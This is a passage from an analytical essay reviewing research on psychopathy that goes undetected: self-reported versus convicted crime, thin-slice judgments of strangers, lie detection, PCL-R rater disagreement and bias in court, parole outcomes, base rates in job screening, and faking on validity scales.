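Of the four models, differential configuration has the best support, though much of it comes from studies that measured something other than crime. It is also the least surprising, since bold people with good impulse control tend to do somewhat better in life, and some of them are callous. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes adolescents who may show an early form of this mix. They were persistently callous but had few conduct problems, little anxiety and little tendency to lash out when provoked. Their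 low anxiety contrasts with the strong stress reactions that Ishikawa and colleagues found, which suggests there may be more than one way for a callous person to stay out of trouble.

### Harm that never reaches a court

A person may have no convictions because he harmed nobody or because nobody caught him. In *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025) asked people about both their crimes and their convictions. They recruited most of the high scorers through a psychopathy nonprofit's website, where visitors can take the triarchic questionnaire, and most of the controls through an online research panel. The final sample had 288 people whose scores were in the top 5% for their gender and 427 controls. The average member of the high-psychopathy group scored above the 99th percentile.

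The researchers interviewed 44 of the high scorers with a 12-item screening version of the Psychopathy Checklist. The average score was 14.3 out of 24, below the cutoff of 18 that clinicians have used, so many of them would not count as psychopaths by that stricter standard.

Nero and colleagues used a money-sharing task to measure how much participants valued other people's welfare. Each participant imagined a list of 100 people, ranked from the person closest to them to a stranger, and named real people for seven positions on it. For each of the seven, they made nine choices between keeping a sum for themselves, from $75 to $155, and splitting $150 equally with that person. A participant who chose to split the $150 when they could have kept $155 would get $75, giving up $80 for the other person.

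Most people give up less as the other person becomes more distant. Nero and colleagues described the decline with the formula v = V₀ / (1 + kN), where v is the amount the participant will give up, V₀ is the amount at a distance of zero, k is how steeply generosity falls, and N is the other person's place on the list. If V₀ is $80, someone with a k of 0.05 would give up $40 for the person in 20th place, while someone with a k of 0.2 would give up $16.

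Generosity fell more steeply in the average member of the high-psychopathy group than in roughly four fifths of the controls. When the researchers entered all three triarchic components together, only meanness predicted this result, which is good evidence that the meanness scale measures callousness rather than boldness or impulsivity. However, the money was hypothetical, so being generous cost participants nothing. The task also explained only about 4% of the difference between the groups in antisocial behavior.

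The gap between the groups was largest for crimes they said they had committed and smaller for charges and convictions.

| | High psychopathy | Controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed at least one crime | 86% | 42% | 13.0 |
| Faced at least one charge | 38% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Had at least one conviction | 32% | 17% | 3.1 |

Nero and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the high-psychopathy group was "1199% more likely" to have committed a crime, because that figure compares odds rather than probabilities. The odds are the number of people who have committed a crime divided by the number who have not. They were 248 to 40, or about 6.2, in the high-psychopathy group and 178 to 249, or about 0.7, among the controls. The odds ratio is therefore almost nine, and it rises to 13 after adjusting for age, gender, income and reasoning ability. But 86% of the high-psychopathy group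 had committed a crime, which is only about twice the 42% among the controls.

By the most common definition of success, having no convictions, 196 of the 288 high scorers were successful psychopaths. At least 156 of those 196, or about 80%, admitted to at least one crime, as did about 30% of the controls without a conviction. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence of good past conduct when the person is highly psychopathic. The list of crimes included minor ones such as truancy and drug possession, but 42% of the high scorers admitted to an assault, compared with 6% of the controls.

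The evidence that psychopathic people are better at getting away with crime is mixed. Among people who admitted to any crime, about 37% of the high-psychopathy group and 41% of the controls had been convicted, which is nearly the same. The difference is larger for particular crimes. In the high-psychopathy group, 122 people admitted to an assault and 20 reported a conviction for one, compared with 27 and 8 among the controls. But the high-psychopathy group was about nine years younger on average, so the police had had less time to catch them.

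These numbers all depend on honest and careful answers, and some answers were clearly wrong. Two controls said they had committed rape and four said they had been charged with it, but five reported a conviction. A few mistakes like these hardly affect the overall percentages, but they make the figures for rare and serious crimes unreliable. People who think of themselves as psychopaths might also exaggerate their crimes, while controls might hide theirs, and either would widen the gap.

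A more basic limitation of the sample is that most of the high scorers had gone looking for information about psychopathy, perhaps because their behavior had already caused them trouble. A callous person whose life is going smoothly has less reason to visit a website about psychopathy. The high scorers also had less education than the controls, although their household incomes were similar. The survey asked about crimes, but a successful person can do a lot of harm legally, for example by taking credit for a colleague's work or deceiving a partner for years.

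The older high scorers reported more antisocial behavior over the past year than the younger ones, while older controls reported less than younger controls. Nero and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they could not tell whether anyone had changed. But if psychopathic people usually learned to control themselves as they aged, the older ones should have been better behaved.

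## Judging strangers from a first impression

People who meet a stranger can seldom look up his criminal record, and a successful psychopath's record may be clean anyway. They have to go by his face, his manner and what he talks about. To test how much people can learn this way, psychologists show volunteers a "thin slice", a recording of a person's behavior that lasts a few seconds or minutes. The volunteers, who don't know the person, rate how psychopathic he seems. The psychologists compare those ratings with a fuller measure of psychopathy, such as the PCL-R.

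### Ten seconds of a prison interview

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Fowler, Lilienfeld and Patrick (2009), in *Detecting psychopathy from thin slices of behavior*. They used videotapes of PCL-R interviews with 96 men in a Florida prison. The interviewer and a second trained observer had each scored every man, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They cut one clip from each interview, nearly always 5, 10 or 20 seconds long. Each clip came from at least ten minutes into the interview and left out any talk of crime, so most of the men were speaking about family, work or school. Some clips had picture and sound, and others had only one.

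Forty students read a short description of psychopathy, watched the clips and rated from 1 to 7 how well each man fit it. They also rated the interpersonal and affective traits separately from the impulsive and antisocial ones. Fowler and colleagues then averaged the students' ratings of each man and correlated the averages with his PCL-R scores.

A later analysis of 88 of these men gives correlations of .35 for the interpersonal and affective traits, .26 for the impulsive and antisocial traits, and .23 for psychopathy overall. All three are too large to explain easily by chance, but they help little in judging one particular man. Eighteen of the 88 men scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. A correlation of .23 implies that if the students had picked the 18 men who seemed most psychopathic overall, about five of those picked would have scored 30 or more, compared with about four if they had picked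 at random.

Even these figures overstate how well one person can judge a stranger, because averaging 40 students' ratings cancels out many of their personal quirks. Judging by how closely the students agreed with one another, a typical student working alone would have reached a correlation of about .2 for the interpersonal and affective traits and a little over .1 for psychopathy overall.

Fowler and colleagues report that the students did better with the 5- and 10-second clips than with the 20-second ones. But each length showed a different group of only about 30 men, and with a sample that small, a true correlation of .35 can easily come out near zero or above .6. Longer recordings usually help a little. In *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions*, one minute of nonverbal behavior predicted other measures somewhat less well than five minutes did,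 and two minutes did nearly as well as five. It would therefore take much better evidence to show that first impressions of psychopathic people get worse with time, perhaps because charm wears away an early sense that something is wrong.

Gillen, Bergstrøm and Forth (2016) reported a similar experiment with female offenders in *Individual Differences and Rating Errors in First Impressions of Psychopathy*. Sixty-seven students watched 10-second clips of 22 women talking about their families. For the 21 women with complete PCL-R data, the correlations between PCL-R scores and the students' average ratings ranged from −.06 to .24, and none was statistically significant. But with 21 women, a correlation has to exceed about .43 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed accuracy as modest as Fowler's, and whether psychopathy is harder to see in women remains open.

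### What the students noticed

The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues analyzed Fowler's clips to find out what the students had reacted to. A coder classified the men's facial expressions frame by frame and timed their hand movements, and a computer program counted different types of words. The team then correlated each cue with the PCL-R scores and with the students' ratings. A cue can help a judge only if it correlates with both.

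Men with higher interpersonal and affective scores gestured more while speaking and used more angry words, such as "hate" and "liar." They were also more likely to give a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin around the eyes. Observers find these smiles more sincere than smiles of the mouth alone, although about 71% of people can produce one without feeling happy. The students correctly took all three cues as signs of psychopathy in this group of men, but they were wrong to treat speaking with few "ums" as another sign.

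The link between these scores and angry words appeared only in clips where the man also gave a Duchenne smile. This result comes from only about 40 clips, and the team couldn't tell why the men were smiling. They may have wanted to please the interviewer, enjoyed fooling her, or felt relaxed in a situation that makes other prisoners nervous.

Other studies don't agree on the cues. In 1978, Bernard Rimé's team also found that psychopathic young offenders gestured more, but they smiled less than the others. In 2013, Jeffrey Hancock's team analyzed how murderers described their crimes. The psychopathic ones said "um" more often, talked more about food, drink and money, and talked less about family and religion. Fowler's men were chatting about school and work, which may be why their "ums" were unrelated to psychopathy. Signs found in one kind of conversation may therefore be useless in another.

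Faked expressions may be especially hard to read. In 2011, Stephen Porter's team asked people to fake expressions that didn't match the pictures they were looking at, such as smiling at a sad scene. Those with stronger psychopathic traits, particularly the interpersonal and affective ones, showed fewer traces of the hidden emotion, possibly because they had less emotion to hide.

### Students making small talk

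Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018), in *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, tried the method on students, who are more like the strangers most people have to judge, such as a new colleague or a first date, than prisoners are. They filmed 105 students talking in groups of three strangers about whatever they liked. The students then filled in the LSRP, which scores callousness and impulsiveness separately.

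Another 108 students each watched the first 90 seconds of three conversations. They filled out the LSRP for each of the nine people in them, with items reworded in the third person, such as "She enjoys manipulating other people's feelings." Some students watched with normal sound, some with no sound, and some with a filtered soundtrack that made the words unintelligible but kept the pitch, loudness and rhythm of the voices.

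Only the judges who could hear the words had any success detecting callousness. Their ratings rose by .10 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in a student's own callousness score, roughly equivalent to a correlation of .10. The figure was close to zero in the other two groups. The .10 barely reached statistical significance, and it was no longer significant once Manson and colleagues took the students' ethnicity into account. Judges detected impulsiveness slightly (.12 to .14) with the filtered sound but not with normal sound, which is odd enough that it may be a fluke.

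The .10 is for judges working alone, so the comparable prison result is the estimate of about .2 for one of Fowler's students. Comparing it with the .35 that forty students reached together makes the two results look further apart than they are.

The judges' ratings depended more on ethnicity than on callousness. They rated white and part-white students as more psychopathic than the others, although the two groups had described themselves similarly. With normal sound, being white raised a student's callousness rating by about as much as a two-standard-deviation increase in self-reported callousness did. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it, partly because they hadn't recorded the judges' ethnicity.

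An earlier analysis of the same videos found that callous students took a larger share of the talking, interrupted more and controlled the topic. Judges could still hear most of this through the filter, but it didn't make their ratings more accurate. If judges detected callousness at all, it was probably from what the students said, though nobody has yet worked out which remarks revealed it.

Students are a hard test because most of them gave answers near the bottom of the callousness scale, averaging 1.9 out of 4, so the judges had to pick up small differences among mostly kind people. In the Florida prison, PCL-R scores ran from 6 to 37, and a fifth of the men were above the usual cutoff. When scores are more spread out, the same ability to tell people apart produces a larger correlation.

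The other difficulty is that the study used the students' self-ratings as the correct answers. If a callous student described himself as kind and a judge saw through him, the study counted the judge as wrong. On average, the judges' ratings were well above the self-ratings (2.36 against 1.90). The judges may have been too suspicious of strangers, or the students may have flattered themselves. Gillen's judges did lean toward suspicion, since they assumed a closer link between psychopathy and violence than the women's own scores showed. Evolutionary psychologists would expect this, because missing a real threat usually does more harm than a false alarm.

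### Trusting and agreeable judges

Before watching the videos, Manson's judges rated their agreement with statements such as "Most people are basically honest." When the videos had normal sound, the more trusting judges were less accurate in rating students with high callousness scores. The effect was small, and the researchers looked for it only after a reviewer suggested it.

Trusting judges may have done worse with high scorers partly because they tended to give everyone lower ratings, and a low rating is further from the truth when the person's score is high. That is probably not the whole explanation, because they also gave lower callousness ratings in the silent videos, where they did no worse with high scorers than with anyone else. Something in the talk itself may have reassured them.

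Empathetic people rated strangers no more accurately than other people did when the video had normal sound, and slightly less accurately when it was silent.

Gillen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of Manson and colleagues' result for trust. Their more agreeable students judged the female offenders' interpersonal and affective traits better, and psychologists usually treat trust as part of agreeableness. But the two studies measured accuracy differently. Gillen and colleagues checked whether a judge ranked the women in the right order, whereas Manson and colleagues checked how far each rating was from the person's own score. A good-natured judge might rate everybody too kindly and still get the order right. For someone deciding whom to avoid, the order matters less than noticing that the worst person is dangerous, so a trusting person's generous ratings could put him at risk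 even if he ranks people well.

### Photographs of faces

A manipulative person has much less chance to be charming in a photograph than in a video. In 2011, Nicholas Holtzman made composite faces from photographs of students who had described themselves as high or low in psychopathy, and found that people could tell the two kinds apart. But blending photographs removes individual features and keeps what the group has in common, so the result doesn't show how well people can judge one person's face.

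*Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* (Olderbak et al., 2021) reports two studies in which people rated psychopathy from photographs of real men, including prisoners, nurses and other members of the community. A trained interviewer had scored all the men on a short version of the Psychopathy Checklist. In the first study, American adults rated 30 faces. In the second, 126 Australian students rated 12 faces, each shown with seven expressions. In both studies, the average judge's ratings correlated only about .1 with the men's checklist scores.

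Judges' correlations in the second study ranged from .76 to −.68, and the worst judge tended to rate the less psychopathic men as more psychopathic. Olderbak and colleagues take this range to mean that people differ greatly in ability. But if 126 people rated only 12 faces at random, some would get correlations almost that extreme. Skill may play a small part, since the students who did better on an intelligence test also judged psychopathy somewhat better. Still, someone who once spotted a fraud from a photograph has no good reason to think they could do it again.

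Judges agreed somewhat about which men looked manipulative. The men's faces accounted for 20% of the variation in these ratings, but only 3% after the researchers controlled for ratings of other traits, such as attractiveness, trustworthiness and intelligence. Controlling for trustworthiness probably removes too much, because looking untrustworthy is close to what "looking manipulative" means. Even so, the judges appear to have formed a general good or bad impression of each face and rated most traits to match.

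### Why charm can still work

Strangers can detect psychopathy in ten seconds, but only barely. Their accuracy is .1 or .2, so many callous people can still make an excellent impression. This partly explains how psychopathic people can be known for their charm and fool so many of those they meet, even though strangers can sometimes detect them.

The instructions matter even more, because Fowler's students had just read that psychopaths are superficially charming, talk smoothly and exploit people. A student who then sees a prisoner smiling and talking with his hands has a reason to rate him high on psychopathy. The description may also explain why the students wrongly counted a lack of "ums" against a man. According to Gillen and colleagues, the students tended to find a man more likable and attractive when they rated him as more psychopathic. They could enjoy his charm and still treat it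 as a sign of psychopathy, because they had read that it might be one. Someone who meets the same man at a party has had no such warning and will probably just like him.

These experiments therefore measure how well people can spot psychopathy when they are looking for it. None of them asked viewers who weren't looking for psychopathy whether they would lend the person money or share an apartment with them, which is closer to the decisions people face in life. Gillen's study comes nearest, because it compared the women's PCL-R scores with how likable the students found them. There was no significant link, though 21 women are too few to rule one out. The judges in all these studies also had nothing to lose by thinking badly of the person in the clip, who was trying to win over an interviewer rather than them.

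The prison result has another weakness. The people who scored the PCL-R had sat through the same interviews the clips came from, and superficial charm is one of the items they scored. If a man's smiles and gestures raised both the interviewer's score for charm and the students' ratings, the two would agree whether or not he cared about anyone. Criminal records help raters score some of the other items, but the correlation was highest for the interpersonal and affective traits, where raters rely most on impressions.

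A feeling of unease about a stranger is therefore weak evidence that the stranger is psychopathic. Suppose an observer judged people in the general population as accurately as Fowler's forty students together judged prisoners, and picked out the 1% of adults who struck him as most psychopathic. Only about 4 in 100 of the people he picked would be among the most psychopathic 1%, which is four times the rate expected by chance. Feeling at ease with someone is also poor evidence that the person is not psychopathic, since most psychopathic people would not stand out to the observer.

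Successful psychopaths would probably be harder to spot than the people in these studies. In the prison sample, the men with more interpersonal and affective traits also tended to be more impulsive and antisocial (a correlation of .51), so the students may have been reacting partly to those tendencies. None of the studies separately examined people who were callous, self-controlled and successful. Angry language was the only cue that correlated with total PCL-R scores in Fowler's clips, and a callous person with good self-control can avoid it when a conversation matters to him.

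## Interviewing for jobs, diagnosis and release from prison

An interviewer has much more information than someone who watches a ten-second clip. She can talk to a man for an hour, ask follow-up questions and read about his past. But he has more reason to deceive her, because her opinion may decide whether he gets a job, a milder diagnosis or an early release.

### Spotting lies from a person's manner

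Most people are only slightly better than chance at telling from someone's manner whether he is lying. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* cites a meta-analysis of 247 samples in which people judged correctly 54% of the time. Professional experience doesn't reliably help. In 2000, Stephen Porter's team showed videotaped speakers to federal parole officers, who did worse than chance. In another experiment, 65 police officers judged correctly 64% of the time, but they were all judging the same murderer, who may have been easy to read.

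In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) tested whether people with psychopathic traits lie more convincingly. They asked 75 adults for their opinions on topics such as nuclear power, then seated them in groups of five. On each turn, one person read on a tablet whether to give a real or a false opinion, then spoke for 20 to 30 seconds. The other four judged whether the opinion was real. The most successful speakers and judges could win £50.

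The judges were right 51.5% of the time, although the liars gave signs. On average, people took 5.5 seconds to start a lie and 4.1 to start a true statement, and their lies were about five seconds shorter. Psychopathic traits were almost unrelated to success at lying (a correlation of .06). With 75 people, the experiment could have missed a small advantage but probably not a large one. People who considered lying acceptable were somewhat better at it (a correlation of .25), perhaps because they had practiced more.

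Psychopathic people seem to lie more often. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* reports this for all three "dark triad" traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical and scheming outlook). People with these traits also tend to think they are good at lying, and psychopathy is especially associated with lying for no reason.

Frequent lying is an advantage when nobody checks the claims, because even an average liar gets away with almost half his lies. Once somebody checks, it becomes a disadvantage, since each lie is another claim that a record or witness might contradict.

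Wright's experiment resembles a job interview in some ways, since the speakers faced their judges and wanted to be believed. It suggests that callous candidates won't be unusually good at inventing things on the spot. But they may invent more, and an interviewer who trusts her sense of who is honest will miss much of it. Candidates can also prepare for weeks, and many will exaggerate something true, such as their part in a successful project, which is probably harder to notice than a made-up opinion.

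### Checking the account against the file

A careful assessor follows a procedure that doesn't depend on noticing lies. She reads the file first so that she knows which parts of the story to test. She covers the same topics with everyone, because a charming man can otherwise choose the subject. She asks him to describe an event from start to finish, without interruption, before she asks for more detail. By then he has committed himself to a version without knowing what she has read. Afterward she compares his main claims with the records and with what other people say about him, and a second rater scores the same material without seeing her scores.

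A Canadian study of 50 men imprisoned for homicide showed how much the file can add to an interview. The researchers compared each man's account with an official report based on police, autopsy and court records. Nine of the men scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. According to the official reports, eight of those nine had killed mainly to get something, such as money or sex, rather than in sudden anger, compared with 42% of the other men. But the psychopathic men described their crimes as about as spontaneous as the other men described theirs. Two thirds of the psychopathic men also left out a major detail, such as stalking the victim beforehand, compared with 31% of the others.

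The men had nothing obvious to gain, since the courts had already convicted them and the interviews were confidential. The researchers saw little outright lying, only omissions and changes of emphasis that a listener would find hard to detect. But the psychopathic men also had more to hide. Among the men who had killed mainly for gain, six of the eight psychopathic men and eight of the fourteen others made the crime sound more impulsive than it was. With so few men, chance could easily explain the difference.

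When a man's account and his file disagree, the assessor should usually give the file more weight on what happened, but files contain errors too. Officials often copy from earlier reports, so three documents that agree may all depend on one witness. The assessor can trace the claim to its origin, or tell the man about the discrepancy and see whether he offers an explanation she can check. If she still can't settle it, she can score the item both ways and see whether her conclusion changes.

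Interviewing people may even make their scores on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised slightly less useful for predicting antisocial behavior. In *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020) cite a large meta-analysis of such predictions. When raters used only files, people who went on to behave antisocially scored 0.60 standard deviations higher than those who did not. When raters also held interviews, the gap was 0.52. Olver and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people talk interviewers into lower scores. The difference is too small to prove that, but they also cite a study of male jail detainees in which those with more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy were better at hiding antisocial behavior and lowering their scores on several risk assessments. So psychopathic people may be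 better than others at influencing an assessment, even if they are no better at telling a single lie.

### How far do experts agree?

Researchers measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two raters always give a person the same score and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Hare's manual gives .86 for a single PCL-R rating of male offenders. Most of that evidence comes from studies in which the raters trained together and scored the same interview.

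Agreement is usually lower in practice. Olver and colleagues pooled 15 samples in which independent professionals had scored the same people for real decisions, and agreement averaged .70. It was .83 in Canada, .67 in Europe and .65 in the United States. Hare, who co-wrote the paper, earns royalties from the checklist, and the authors support its use in court, so they had little reason to understate agreement.

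The American samples all came from hearings on whether to keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end. In 23 such trials in Texas, an expert for each side had reported a PCL-R score for the same man. The state's experts gave an average score of 25.9 and the defense's experts 18.0, and the intraclass correlation was only .39. The state's expert gave the higher score in 17 cases, and in 14 of those the gap was more than 6 points, which measurement error alone should produce less than 5% of the time. In eight cases only the state's expert scored the man at 30 or above, and in one case both experts did.

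Lawyers may have caused part of this gap by hiring experts whose opinions suited them. In the experiment reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, lawyers did not choose the experts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. Murrie told Pacific Standard, for *Bias in the Court*, that experts still thought only other people were prone to this bias, with those in public jobs blaming private practitioners and older experts blaming younger ones.

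Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, had two independent raters score 44 of the disputed Texas cases from the files. The two raters agreed almost perfectly (.95 across these and 44 comparison cases), but they agreed poorly with the state's experts (.29) and even less with the defense's (.14). They also gave higher scores than the experts had. A court that averages two experts' scores may therefore still end up far from a neutral rater's score. But the raters' close agreement doesn't prove they were right, because two people reading the same file can make the same mistakes.

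Raters disagree most about the items that matter most for detecting callousness. Hare's manual gives agreement of about .50 for items such as lack of remorse and superficial charm, compared with .70 to .80 for items that raters can score from records of behavior. Two experts may therefore agree closely on a man's total score because they agree about his crimes, while disagreeing about whether he cares about anyone. If he has no criminal record, they have less of the evidence that raters agree on.

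Training and neutrality both seem to make evaluators' scores more consistent. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* describes a study of 14 evaluators who had assessed 558 offenders in Texas. Some evaluators gave consistently higher scores than others, but the differences were smaller among the 11 who had attended a training workshop. According to Olver and colleagues, differences between raters accounted for about 32% of the variation in scores overall and 20% among the trained evaluators. In *Field inter-rater reliability of the psychopathy checklist–revised*, raters at a prison intake unit and a treatment center in Ontario, who were not working for one side of a court case, agreed slightly better than the raters in Hare's own research.

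### Decisions about release

Many prisoners can apply for conditional release, which lets them serve part of their sentence in the community under supervision. In *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009) examined the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons, including their PCL-R scores and complete release histories. The psychopathic men were about 2.5 times as likely to be granted release when they applied, even though they had committed more violent and nonviolent crimes and had a high rate of reoffending. If the 2.5 is an odds ratio, as such figures often are, and the boards released half of the non-psychopathic applicants, they would have released about 71% of the psychopathic ones.

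Porter and colleagues predicted this result because they expected psychopathic men to act convincingly at their hearings. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since the researchers worked from files and did not watch the hearings. Men with long criminal histories may also know more about how to prepare an application.

Other boards seem to have been harder to persuade. Guy, Kusaj and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of the HCR-20, LS/CMI, and PCL-R on Decisions*, studied 5,181 people serving life sentences in California, of whom 11% got parole. Psychologists assessed them with the PCL-R and two broader measures of the risk of reoffending. The parole board was far more likely to release those the psychologists rated low risk. Once Guy and colleagues accounted for the broader measures, PCL-R scores had little influence on the decisions. In a study of 207 sex offenders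 in Massachusetts, interpersonal and affective traits were unrelated to release decisions overall, but men who scored high on both those traits and the impulsive, antisocial ones were less likely to get out.

The Canadian finding may still be right despite these results, because the boards, the prisoners and the rules all differed. The California board had a formal risk assessment for each prisoner, so charm may have had less influence on its decisions. Researchers could test this directly by giving some board members the assessment before the hearing and others only afterward.

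Boards also consider how a prisoner behaves in treatment. Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree had reported that sex offenders who scored higher on psychopathy and behaved better in treatment were almost four times as likely as the others to commit a serious new offense. This looked like strong evidence that psychopathic men fake reform, and a board that accepted the finding might have held a psychopathic man's good behavior against him.

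This result did not hold in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005), which followed the same men for longer and used a national police database with more complete records. Psychopathy still predicted reoffending, but behavior in treatment no longer did, either alone or in combination with psychopathy. The longer follow-up did not explain the change, but the better records seemed to matter, since they reduced the differences between the groups.

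A year later, Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, found a result closer to the opposite of the original one. Among men with PCL-R scores of 25 or more, those who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offenses sooner. This pattern was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded men who had dropped out. A psychopathic man's good behavior in treatment is therefore not a warning sign, but it isn't strong evidence of reform.

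### Screening job applicants

Some employers would like to screen out psychopathic job applicants. This is difficult mainly because there are so few of them. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%, which is probably better than any interviewer could manage. The table compares its results for 1,000 job applicants, 1% of whom are psychopathic, and 1,000 male prisoners, 15% of whom are. The 15% is at the low end of the range for prisoners given in *Kan psykopati behandles* (2012), a Norwegian review, which is 15 to 25%.

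| | Job applicants | Male prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic people | 10 | 150 |
| Psychopathic people the test flags | 8 | 120 |
| Other people the test flags | 198 | 170 |
| Share of flagged people who are psychopathic | 8 of 206 (4%) | 120 of 290 (41%) |
| Share of cleared people who are psychopathic | 2 of 794 (0.3%) | 30 of 710 (4%) |

The test is equally accurate in both groups, but a flagged prisoner is about ten times as likely to be psychopathic as a flagged applicant. An employer who rejected every flagged applicant would turn away about 25 people who aren't psychopathic for each one who is.

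The employer might still think the screening worthwhile, since it would cut the share of psychopathic people in the pool from 1% to about 0.3%. An employer with 20 good candidates for each job could easily do without a fifth of them. Most of the harm would fall on the rejected applicants, especially if other employers used the same test and rejected the same people.

A less accurate method has almost no benefit to offset that drawback. If an interviewer judged both psychopathic and other applicants correctly 54% of the time, the average accuracy for detecting lies, she would flag about 461 people. Only about 5 of them would be psychopathic, or one in 85, compared with one in 100 if she picked people at random.

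A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If the 206 flagged applicants took such a test with the same accuracy, it would flag about 46 of them, of whom about 6, or one in seven, would be psychopathic. A second interview would probably help less, because a candidate who charmed the first interviewer will probably charm the next one too. Checking his account of his last job with people who worked there is more independent of the first interview, provided the employer doesn't speak only to references he chose.

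An employer can also raise the base rate by looking closely only at applicants who have already given cause for concern, such as a job title that a former employer doesn't confirm. Most of these applicants still won't be psychopathic, since many ordinary people exaggerate on a résumé. But the employer can turn someone down for inventing a job without diagnosing him, and the applicant can dispute that finding in a way that he could never dispute an interviewer's impression of his character.

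## Using questionnaires when people want to look good

The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure includes the statement "I don't have much sympathy for people," and other psychopathy questionnaires contain many like it. Anyone who can see what such a statement is about can mark it false, and an employer can't check the answer as she could check a job title. A questionnaire also doesn't allow the follow-up questions that might expose a false answer in an interview.

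Psychologists use these questionnaires anyway, partly because they are quick. A PCL-R interview typically takes about 90 minutes, whereas a thousand people can fill in a questionnaire online in an afternoon. Questionnaires also cover thoughts and feelings that rarely appear in a person's file. Callous people can be surprisingly frank, too. Someone who sees nothing wrong with using other people has little reason to hide it from a researcher who will never learn his name. Even Cleckley, who considered his patients untruthful, wrote that they sometimes admitted their faults with apparent honesty, though usually after they saw they couldn't get away with denying them.

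### How validity scales work

Some questionnaires contain a validity scale, a set of items meant to detect people who aren't answering honestly. To detect faking good, the scale lists virtues that hardly anyone has. The original PPI has 14 of these items, based on the seven deadly sins, and the revised version includes "I have never wished harm on someone else." A person who claims one or two such virtues may be telling the truth, but someone who claims nearly all of them is probably exaggerating.

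Scales that detect "faking bad" work in a similar way. They list odd symptoms that even real patients seldom report. A defendant who is pretending to be mentally ill may claim too many of them, but so may someone who isn't reading the questions.

The method assumes that a person who lies about being callous will also lie about small faults. A careful liar can get around it by denying the callousness and admitting that he sometimes loses his temper. The imitator described earlier believes that he cares about people, so he denies being callous in good faith, and a scale for deliberate faking won't detect him. Some scales are also meant to measure self-deception, but a man can judge himself realistically in most respects and still be wrong about whether he cares about people.

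### Do psychopathic people claim more virtues?

If psychopathic people habitually fake good, those who score high on psychopathy should also claim more unlikely virtues. Ray, Hall and colleagues tested this in *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* by pooling studies that used the PPI, the PPI-R or the LSRP together with a validity scale. They found 82 suitable articles, but only three reported the correlations they needed, so they wrote to the researchers behind the others. They ended up with 45 studies.

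| | Correlation with faking good | Correlation with faking bad |
|---|---|---|
| Total psychopathy score | −.11 | .27 |
| First factor (boldness in the PPI, callousness in the LSRP) | .00 | .07 |
| Second factor (impulsive and antisocial traits) | −.16 | .32 |

Psychopathic people claimed slightly fewer virtues than others. The zero correlation between the first factor and faking good combines two different results. Fearless dominance, the PPI's measure of boldness, correlated at .05 with faking good, which was not statistically significant, while the callous part of the LSRP correlated at −.11.

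The link with faking bad could mean that psychopathic people exaggerate their problems or that they really have more of them. Careless answers could also explain part of the link. Someone who answers the PPI-R at random will score about 328 on average, while young adults usually average between 275 and 300. Random answers also add points on the faking-bad scale, so a few careless people in a sample can make the two scores rise together.

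The negative correlation with faking good is just as hard to interpret. Callous people may not care about looking virtuous, and an impulsive man who says he has wished harm on someone is probably telling the truth. But faking would also produce this correlation. A callous man who wants to look good denies his callousness and claims some virtues, so he looks in the data like a kind person with a high score for faking good. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out, because they had no independent way to tell whose answers were true.

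### Correcting the scores

In *The inverse relation between psychopathy and faking good*, Verschuere, Uzieblo and colleagues (2014) tried to separate the two explanations. They reanalyzed data from 675 people who had answered questions about psychopathy, faking good and antisocial behavior, such as drug abuse and delinquency. They reasoned that if faking had distorted the psychopathy scores, adjusting for it statistically should make those scores better predictors of antisocial behavior. If a low score for faking good instead reflects a real disregard for convention, which is part of psychopathy, the adjustment would remove useful information and make the psychopathy scores worse predictors.

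The links with antisocial behavior became weaker. Verschuere and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people score low on faking good because of their personality, not because of biased answers.

However, the participants also reported their own antisocial behavior, which leaves room for the other explanation. A man who hides his callousness will probably hide his drug use too, so he scores low on both. A few people like him can make callousness and drug use look more closely connected than they are. Adjusting for faking would remove this false connection, so the links would weaken in that case as well.

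In *Does Response Distortion Statistically Affect the Relations Between Self-Report Psychopathy Measures*, Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by comparing questionnaires with other kinds of evidence on 1,661 offenders in prisons and court-ordered drug treatment. The other evidence was PCL-R ratings, interviews about antisocial personality disorder, results from a laboratory task and, for new prisoners, a year of disciplinary reports.

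They ran 378 tests of whether psychopathy questionnaires predicted these outcomes less well for people whose validity scales suggested distorted answers. Only 3% of the tests showed this, about as many as chance would produce. They ran another 378 tests of whether adjusting for distortion improved the predictions. It did in 17% of them, well above the 2.5% expected by chance, but the improvements were small.

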